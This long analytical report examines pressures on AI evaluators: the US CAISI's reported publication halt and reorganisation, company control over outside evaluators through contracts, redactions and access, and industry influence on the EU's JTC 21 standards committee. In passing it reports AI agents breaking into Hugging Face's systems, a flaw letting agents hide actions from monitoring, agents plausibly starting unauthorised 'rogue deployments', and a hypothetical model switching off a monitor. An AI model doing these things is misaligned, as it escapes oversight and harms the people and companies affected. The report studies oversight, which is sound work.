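Fall resigned on 20 July. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, cited two unnamed sources for the news, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported Commerce's confirmation the same day. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Arvind Raman, the NIST director who became acting head, had spent several weeks reviewing candidates.

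That may be true, but the department's April statement, which Mitchell quoted, did not call the appointment temporary. It presented Fall as "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. Raman had also been in office less than three weeks when Fall resigned. Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks but still had none in November. No report links Fall's departure to a dispute over findings, although the centre's influence was shrinking when he left. NDTV noted that the White House had just left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new federal programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, while naming Commerce as a participant.

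The autumn renaming looks less pointed than the 2025 one, which took the word "safety" out of the centre's title. Trump had started calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. NIST also retitled its general page on the subject, which is now called *Super intelligence* and was last modified on 30 September. The centre's new name is therefore weak evidence of what the White House thought of its work.

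On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and reporting to Trump and Wiles. Eight days later the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official cited in the story attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI. Neither the White House nor Commerce immediately commented.

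In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, said that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The two reports may describe the same change at different stages, or one may have some details wrong.

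An informal reporting line makes external pressure hard to identify. If Commerce had formally put Kratsios and Cairncross in charge, their instructions about the centre's priorities would probably be lawful direction. The Information cited a senior Commerce official who said that in roughly April, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre. If so, Cairncross may have had some authority over CAISI when he reportedly told it in June to stop publishing. But neither report mentions a written agreement showing what he could decide, so it is unclear whether the phone call was ordinary management or outside interference.

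### Secrecy, rivalry and standing

Some of this has explanations other than a wish to bury bad results, the most serious of which is national security. Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker or a rival government. Budd asked for publication but accepted this concern and praised the NSA's expertise. Lutnick, by contrast, complained when he renamed the centre in 2025 that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

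Security is a better reason for withholding methods and specific weaknesses than for withholding an overall rating. A government could publish that a model passed or failed a class of test and keep the details classified. The Journal described the halt as covering model assessments in general while agencies carried out the order, and nobody reported that officials had sorted the findings by how dangerous they were. A blanket halt may have been a sensible way to gain a few weeks, but it is harder to justify on security grounds in November.

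Rivalry between agencies explains some of the events, regardless of what the tests found. The Journal's sources said that the executive order was a win for Cairncross and Bessent, and that some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross wanted more say over model testing. Other officials resented him because they thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI already did. By 18 June, Axios was reporting a clash between Cairncross and Bessent. An official fighting over who tests models might keep a competing office's next report from the public, whether its findings were alarming or reassuring.

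People outside government also differed over testing. OpenAI held discussions with administration officials about preserving CAISI's power, according to the Journal's sources, and in early June it published a policy proposal that called for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities. This was the best-known company lobbying over CAISI in these months, and it sought to strengthen the centre, whereas the reported instructions to keep quiet came from government. Sacks warned that an overzealous testing process could slow the deployment of models, whoever ran the tests.

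OpenAI may have preferred a tester it knew to one with more power to delay its products. CAISI could only advise, and it had worked with the leading developers since the Biden administration. AI analysts told the Journal that the new process might disrupt companies' release plans if the companies feared that security officials would judge a model risky and slow its release. OpenAI may also have thought CAISI was good at the job. Either way, the events don't fit regulatory capture by the AI industry well, because the largest reported blow to CAISI went against what a major company had asked for.

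The last explanation is that moving closer to the White House could help the centre by giving it more prominence and perhaps money. The Associated Press reported this view from supporters alongside critics' fear that politicians would mute or alter findings to please the industry. The supporters' argument deserves some weight, because CAISI had not had much influence over Mythos or GPT-5.6 while in Commerce. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* also quotes Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the new task force, who said in October that the government was not "just going to sit around" and wait for companies to vouch for themselves. The government would need people who can run tests to check companies' claims.

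Funding is less certain because Congress controls most of it. In June a House committee worked on a bill that would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House spending rules then allowed. A separate draft bill would have authorised $100 million. Putting the centre's duties in law would also make it harder for a later administration to dismantle, which access to a president does not do. If its three senior officials moved out, the centre might gain influence at the top of government but lose the people who ran its work.

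### The British comparison

AISI shows that a testing body can be close to a government and still publish its results. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network called "Zero Energy". AISI had spent five months building and securing the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in just over five hours without human help. AISI said that a model had solved the test the first time anyone used it, and that its results probably understated what the models could do.

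The announcement was awkward for OpenAI and somewhat embarrassing for AISI, whose new test had barely held up in its first use. It also dealt with cyber capabilities, which the American administration preferred to handle through classified work. AISI disclosed the result, the time taken and the test's limits, including that it had no human defenders and none of the safeguards that normally stop models from helping with attacks. This weakens the claim that security requires testers to publish nothing, but it does not prove that CAISI could have published everything it found, since American testers may hold information that AISI doesn't have.

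AISI also has a much larger budget than CAISSI, about eight times as large according to the Associated Press. Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The two funding ratios differ mostly because Transformer counts the federal loan as part of CAISSI's funding, and both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Neither outlet gave an official British figure with its ratio, so the exact multiple is uncertain. The further £120 million that Britain promised in October will probably widen the gap.

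AISI's money and closeness to power don't guarantee its freedom to publish. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in 2025, so the institute has close links to the security services as well as to ministers. It has published while the government wanted to draw attention to AI risks. In the same week as the December result, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI. An alarming finding that the government wanted to keep quiet would be a harder test of AISI's freedom to publish.

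### Federal threats to state regulators

The US government has put pressure on state AI regulators much more openly. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, aimed at state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. The order used both lawsuits and money:

- It told the Attorney General to create a task force whose sole job would be to challenge such laws in court.
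- It told Commerce to identify the most onerous laws, and made the states that had them ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allowed.
- It told other agencies to consider giving certain grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or that promised not to enforce one while they received the money.

In a lawsuit, the state can answer in public, and a judge decides. If a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, the government is entitled to say so. But even a weak case costs the state money to fight, and the prospect of one may discourage a small regulator from enforcing its rules.

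The grant conditions work differently. A state might keep its AI law for fear of a catastrophe and still agree not to enforce it because it needs federal money for something else. The condition can make an auditor's finding useless by ensuring that nobody acts on it, even though it doesn't tell the auditor what to find. Supporters of the order would reply that dozens of conflicting state laws burden companies that sell the same model across the country, and that Washington should set one standard. That is a reasonable position on who should regulate AI, but threatening a state's funding does not show whether a particular rule is good.

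The push continued in 2026. Axios reported that Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council had worked with Sacks and another adviser to promote a federal law that would override state AI laws. The draft bill with $100 million for CAISI also contained such an override. It would have greatly strengthened CAISI by putting it in charge of licensing and overseeing independent verification organisations. Most Democrats found the override too broad, according to Transformer, and the disagreement left the bill with almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

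The threats did not stop every state from legislating. Illinois passed its law on audits of large developers in 2026, and California's scheme for verification organisations became law that September. These two laws don't show how many other states dropped or weakened a bill, or whether regulators will enforce existing laws. Publicity did not deter the president, who signed the order in public and wanted credit for it.

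### How far anonymous reports can be trusted

Sometimes only anonymous officials can reveal an unwritten instruction, and such sources can be accurate. The Daily Signal's two sources were right about Fall's resignation, which Commerce confirmed within hours. A report is more convincing when outlets with separate sources agree and the government declines to deny it. The halt to publication meets this standard fairly well, since the Journal reported the instruction in June and the Associated Press found in November that the centre had stopped publishing.

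The number of articles can overstate the evidence, though. Slashdot and Financial Express both drew on the Washington Post's account of Burns's removal, so they add no new evidence. Some of the officials who described Cairncross's instructions may have been on the losing side of his dispute with Commerce, and readers cannot adjust for that without knowing their names. Transformer was arguing for a stronger CAISI when it described the centre as sidelined, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is a large donor to AI safety work. Its claim that CAISI's tests hardly counted could be right, but these interests are a reason to seek a second source.

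Motive is the hardest thing to establish from reports like these. One official may think Burns lost his job because of Anthropic, while the person who made the decision may have been angry that nobody had consulted him. A source may also remember a caller's request as an order. The wording matters because asking CAISI to pause until agencies had agreed on security rules is very different from telling it to withhold an inconvenient result.

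Officials reportedly interfered with who ran the centre, what it published and whom it answered to, but the reports contain no allegation that anyone altered a test result. They also do not include the contents of the unpublished assessments, which might have warned of a serious danger, cleared a model that Commerce had restricted, or been too routine to interest anyone outside the field.

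## Reported company pressure on outside evaluators

Companies' influence over private evaluators is better documented than the White House's dealings with CAISI, because OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts and several evaluators have described the terms they accepted. Private evaluators need a company's consent to test an unreleased model, so the company can shape their work by deciding what to show them, for how long and on what conditions. Much of this influence falls outside the definition of external pressure, since nobody makes a threat or asks for a particular result, but it can still change what the public learns.

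### Influence without orders

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* noted in October 2026. In many cases OpenAI also approves individual members of the review team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article from a magazine whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. A company could use this power to avoid strict testers, though both companies kept working with METR after it found flaws in their systems.

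Companies can also pay their evaluators. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or as credits for using its models. Some decline, and OpenAI said payment never depends on the result. METR acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that five large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. METR uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so losing them would hurt all of this work. It could probably afford to replace some of them, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model.

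Accenture, a consulting firm, has closer commercial ties to the company it will evaluate. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly. The two companies had already announced a joint business group in December 2025, so Accenture could lose more than an evaluation fee if the relationship worsened. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include not holding its shares or receiving funding from it. Paying Accenture is hard to reconcile with those criteria unless they exempt fees for the evaluation itself. Anthropic has acknowledged that the industry has no settled standards for funding evaluators. The ties show a conflict of interest, but they don't show that it has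 changed a finding. A randomised experiment with auditors in another industry gives better evidence on whether payment changes findings.

Too little time can limit an evaluation as much as too little money. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. Reuters reported that they received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. The two non-profits praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, so the case is evidence of a short deadline but not that OpenAI meant it to weaken their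 report.

Kalkar and colleagues cite Charnock and colleagues (2026) for reports that developers restrict what evaluators can learn about a model, and Stosz and colleagues (2025) for reports that developers demand "razor-thin" turnaround times. They also cite Stein and colleagues (2024) on the conflicts of interest that can arise when a company commissions and pays for its own evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues do not say in their summary how common these practices are. One of them, Rumman Chowdhury, runs an evaluation company, which might benefit from stronger rights of access.

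A company can withhold its models from evaluators altogether. A May 2024 blog post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, pointed out that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. Evaluators now have far more access, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) that companies still grant it at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time.

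Confidentiality agreements give companies more direct control over what evaluators publish. The contract extracts that OpenAI published in 2025 require evaluators to submit their publications for written approval. They also treat results as confidential if the model is not publicly available on the proposed publication date. Under that clause, OpenAI could keep test results private by never releasing the model. In one extract, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

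Another clause makes the agreement's terms confidential. An evaluator bound by it could not freely tell the public what it had agreed to, and might breach the contract by publicly describing a dispute over those terms. A rule requiring disclosure of pressure would do little to help such an evaluator unless it overrode the clause.

The evidence is thinnest on pressure from what evaluators hope to gain later. Nguyen and colleagues want rules that stop evaluation from becoming "a waystation to frontier company employment", but they give no example of a tester who softened a finding to get a job. Evaluators might also hope for a takeover, which could be worth more than a job. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned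 it down, and is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. Its refusal counts in its favour, but any evaluator that hopes for such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the likely buyer. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. That might make it more dependent on fees from developers, though no such increase is documented.

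### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" in a post that appears in Secondo Piano News' *L'AI fa paura, freniamo*. The promise was part of a plan to slow the development of more capable AI so that safety work could catch up. According to his essay, quoted in the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether models behaved as intended, both during and after training.

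According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei also wrote in the essay that evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, could talk directly to staff, and would publish their conclusions without editorial control by Anthropic. The company could remove sensitive information but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is generous, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisor.

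OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

In private negotiations, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring a team embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but also make the evaluators depend on one company while they were there.

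Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information as standard practice, and said evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions.

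Anthropic had apparently softened its position by 8 October, a few days before the story appeared, so publication cannot explain the change. But Anthropic may already have known that reporters were asking questions, and it also faced an open letter that evaluators had published in September. The letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, demands independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. It also opposes other significant business ties between embedded evaluators and the companies they assess.

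### What the terms allow

Anthropic set out its terms on 15 October, and those for METR come close to what Amodei promised. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly challenge those redactions without revealing the withheld information.

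Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. SecureBio might naturally want to avoid a quarrel with Anthropic before that decision, though a company may reasonably want to get to know an evaluator before sharing more secrets with it. Reuters did not report that SecureBio had held anything back.

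OpenAI had tried a form of embedding before the September promises. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test its internal system for monitoring AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report but that the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose those redactions on their own.

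On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, another research lab that tests AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's offer of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which is narrower than employee-like access. The terms for METR and Redwood's earlier pilot appear below with some of the newer terms.

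| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, with redactions they could not disclose |
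| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions whose effect it can explain |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | Results, except those on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, give it some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so the terms work like a small pressure disclosure rule.

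The rules on talking to staff are more restrictive. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore probably couldn't report a problem to Apollo without the company knowing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

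OpenAI's staff may already be wary of talking to outsiders. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. It is unclear whether the dismissals were justified. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week, and asking colleagues why they had to, given Altman's promise. He may have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms fit his account.

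OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also acknowledged that METR's assignment, which covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The four pilots are limited, but they give outsiders more access than they had in 2024, and no law required OpenAI to offer them.

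### Correcting a fact or controlling a conclusion

Companies have good reasons to keep some of what evaluators learn confidential. Publishing a model's weaknesses could create a security risk, and describing how a company trains its models could help a rival. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its online systems. METR believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive.

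Trade secrets are hard to separate from safety information because the same facts can matter to both. If a model learned to deceive its testers because of how a company rewarded it in training, an evaluator can't fully explain the danger without describing the reward. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A company often knows its systems better than an outside evaluator does, so its review can catch mistakes before publication. But it could do this with only a right to comment, and a right of approval also lets it decide what counts as a mistake.

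Suppose an evaluator reports that a model switched off a monitoring tool in 12 of 100 test runs. The company shows from its logs that three of the 12 were duplicates, so the evaluator changes the result to 9 of 97. Anyone with the logs could check this correction. If the company then asks the evaluator to say that the model "interacted with" the tool instead of "switched off", it is trying to control the conclusion, because nothing in the logs supports the new wording.

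In a Financial Express opinion article, an investor proposes similar limits on company influence. Companies could challenge errors, supply evidence and point out information that would create a credible security risk, but evaluators would keep control of their technical conclusions. Where publication might cause harm, an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold, and the published record would include the reasons for redactions and any material disagreement. The proposal does not specify who would appoint and pay the reviewer, who might face the same pressures as the evaluator.

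METR has tried two simpler methods. When METR (2026) updated its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, it also published the original review, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can judge whether the changes look like corrections. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and assessed whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions were sound. Both methods depend on the company letting the evaluator see enough of the material and say enough about it.

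### Legal action against critics

A company can also pressure people through the courts. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI served subpoenas on several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project. A subpoena orders someone to hand over documents or testify, and answering one can be expensive for a small organisation. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about a Californian AI safety bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether Musk was involved. It had some basis for asking, because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring, but messages about a state bill seem to have little to do with that question.

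These groups campaign and publish criticism, but they don't certify AI systems or write the standards for testing them, so a subpoena to one of them is not external pressure on an overseer. Such a subpoena might still worry an evaluator that was considering criticising the same company. The evaluators' own accounts describe limits on access and publication and do not mention lawsuits.

### Unwelcome findings and self-restraint

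Evaluators have published findings that companies probably did not welcome. METR and Redwood's summary of their OpenAI pilot described several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A METR employee found several weaknesses in Anthropic's equivalent systems in a test published in March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve that report, but they could approve or withhold their own non-public information.

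The same report describes the concessions METR made to get the companies' cooperation. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR said its need for strong working relationships affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest, but it stood by its conclusions.

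METR and Redwood also disclosed that they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This influence did not require a threat, and it is the clearest documented case of a company's position affecting what an evaluator wrote.

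## Studies of who shapes AI standards and rules

Companies also help write the standards and rules that govern AI, and researchers and campaigners have tried to find out who shapes the result. Much of their data comes from the European Union, where the standards committee JTC 21 drafts texts that can gain legal force.

### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have tended to lay down broad requirements and leave the technical details to standards bodies. The AI Act takes this approach to high-risk systems, which include many used in workplaces, schools and critical infrastructure. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, points out, for example, that the Act requires the risk from a high-risk system to be "acceptable" once its developer has taken precautions, but does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

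The people who write the standards have to make that value judgment or avoid it. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told the campaigners that standards bodies tend to specify a process more than an outcome. A developer could then follow every step and still sell a biased system.

The European Commission described how a standard becomes official in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

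1. The Commission asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular requirements. It made its first request on AI in 2023 and revised it in 2025.
2. JTC 21 writes drafts, and anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry.
3. The national standards bodies that belong to CEN and CENELEC vote on the text.
4. The Commission checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

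The citation gives developers who follow the standard a presumption of compliance. For most high-risk systems, developers also assess their own compliance, so often no outside inspector would notice that a standard was too weak. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act when it replied to the Ombudsman.

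### Who sits on JTC 21

National standards bodies appoint JTC 21's experts. A company with offices in several countries can pay to join the standards body in each one and put an employee on each national committee. These committees decide their countries' positions and votes. Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment can take part with EU funding, but they have no vote. The experts who draft the text in the working groups represent themselves and their employers.

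CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It identified 143 people by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, adding others they named in their posts, and finding a few more through conference pages and similar sources.

| Whom they work for | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
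| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society groups | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55% counts both companies and consultancies. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and almost a quarter for American ones. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, while most European companies had one.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, acknowledged that its list of JTC 21 members was incomplete and that it couldn't confirm everyone's membership. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the true share of companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the missing 57 were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect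 a bias in who mentions the committee online. That seems optimistic, because a consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise a seat on it than a civil servant does.

The Commission later cited a different figure, based on a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 sent to members in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still in the majority. Consultants may explain the discrepancy. In Corporate Europe Observatory's data, companies make up only 38% of members when consultancies are excluded. The Commission did not say how many members answered the questionnaire or whether "independents" included consultants.

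Consultants are hard to classify because the classification depends on who pays them, and they do not have to declare their clients publicly. Several people told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. One anonymous expert saw people from seven countries make very similar points in a meeting and later realised that they all had the same line manager. These are anecdotes, mostly from unnamed sources who may have lost arguments to the companies they describe. A published list of members and clients would let others check these accounts.

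A headcount also shows little about who does the work. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed its business and at most five wrote the standards. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), Microsoft employees regularly lead the German, British and Irish delegations to JTC 21. They must present the position their national committee agreed, so Microsoft does not gain three votes. But a delegation leader can choose which questions to raise and how strongly to support a position. Corporate interests made up 56% of the French national committee, 50% of the British and 58% of the Dutch. These figures are more reliable than the LinkedIn count because those three bodies publish who takes part.

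The Commission defended industry's large role as a "functional feature" of standards, which are highly technical and need input from the companies that will use them. This is a good reason to have companies on the committee, because a standard offers no protection if nobody can apply it. But it does not determine how many seats companies should have or justify keeping their names from the public.

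### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the Commission was failing to make the process open and accountable. That September the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which put 13 questions to the Commission. They covered how closely it monitored the drafting, what the public could see and which interests had seats. She also asked to inspect documents, including a list of members with their affiliations.

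Anjinho relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". In 2024 it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the judgments.

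In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting, but it conceded little on openness. It said it held no record of members' employers, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It argued that the 2024 judgment doesn't cover drafts, minutes or agendas, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when cited. It also said that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards, and that it therefore considered itself bound to refuse.

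The legal argument may be right, but it means the public gets access when the standard is hardest to change. Someone who reads the final standard can see that a clause is weak, but not who weakened it or what reasons they gave. The public enquiry helps a little by letting outsiders comment on a finished draft.

Corporate Europe Observatory suggested adopting the rules that govern the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a fair objection to copying the whole rule, but a narrower rule could let companies stay and require every member to name their employer or client.

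In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, welcomed the Commission's explanation of its monitoring but considered the transparency problem unresolved. She noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness. Her office's case page still listed no outcome on 19 October.

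Even published affiliations and minutes would not reveal a call from a company to a member's employer, or from an official to the committee's chair, unless someone had a duty to record it. The committee's current code of conduct instead restricts disclosure, barring members from revealing who said something outside the official minutes, or whom that person works for, without consent.

### The Commission's own influence

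Corporate Europe Observatory focused on companies, but the Commission also has several ways to influence JTC 21. It chooses the subjects of the standards, receives a progress report every six months and decides whether a finished standard gets legal effect. It can write its own "common specifications" if the committee's work falls short. It gives grants to CEN and CENELEC, and to the four organisations that represent wider interests. One of these, the consumer organisation ANEC, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds.

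Seven Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as non-voting observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act and sent back criticisms of their level of detail, scope and structure. The Commission says its officials explain the law and don't write the standards. It also says it isn't allowed to interfere in technical content as long as the drafts follow proper procedure and match the legislation.

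Most of this is lawful direction, because EU law makes the Commission responsible for requesting and assessing standards. Such direction can also protect the public. If officials had stayed silent until drafting ended, JTC 21 might have spent years on texts that the Commission would have had to reject.

Law and technical content are hard to keep separate, though. For example, an official might tell a working group that a draft's limit on error rates is too strict for the Commission to cite. This is legal advice if the official means that the limit goes beyond the Act, but external pressure if a commissioner has asked for cheaper compliance before a trade negotiation. The members would hear the same words in either case, and they would have good reason to give way because a standard without a citation is much less useful to their employers. No evidence shows that an official has applied such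 pressure, but the minutes are not public, so outsiders couldn't easily find out if one had.

The best-documented intervention worked against the large companies. According to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and its international counterpart, American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the corresponding European one. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't meet the Act's requirements, partly because it defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said the international definition would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profits.

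### Late standards and postponed duties

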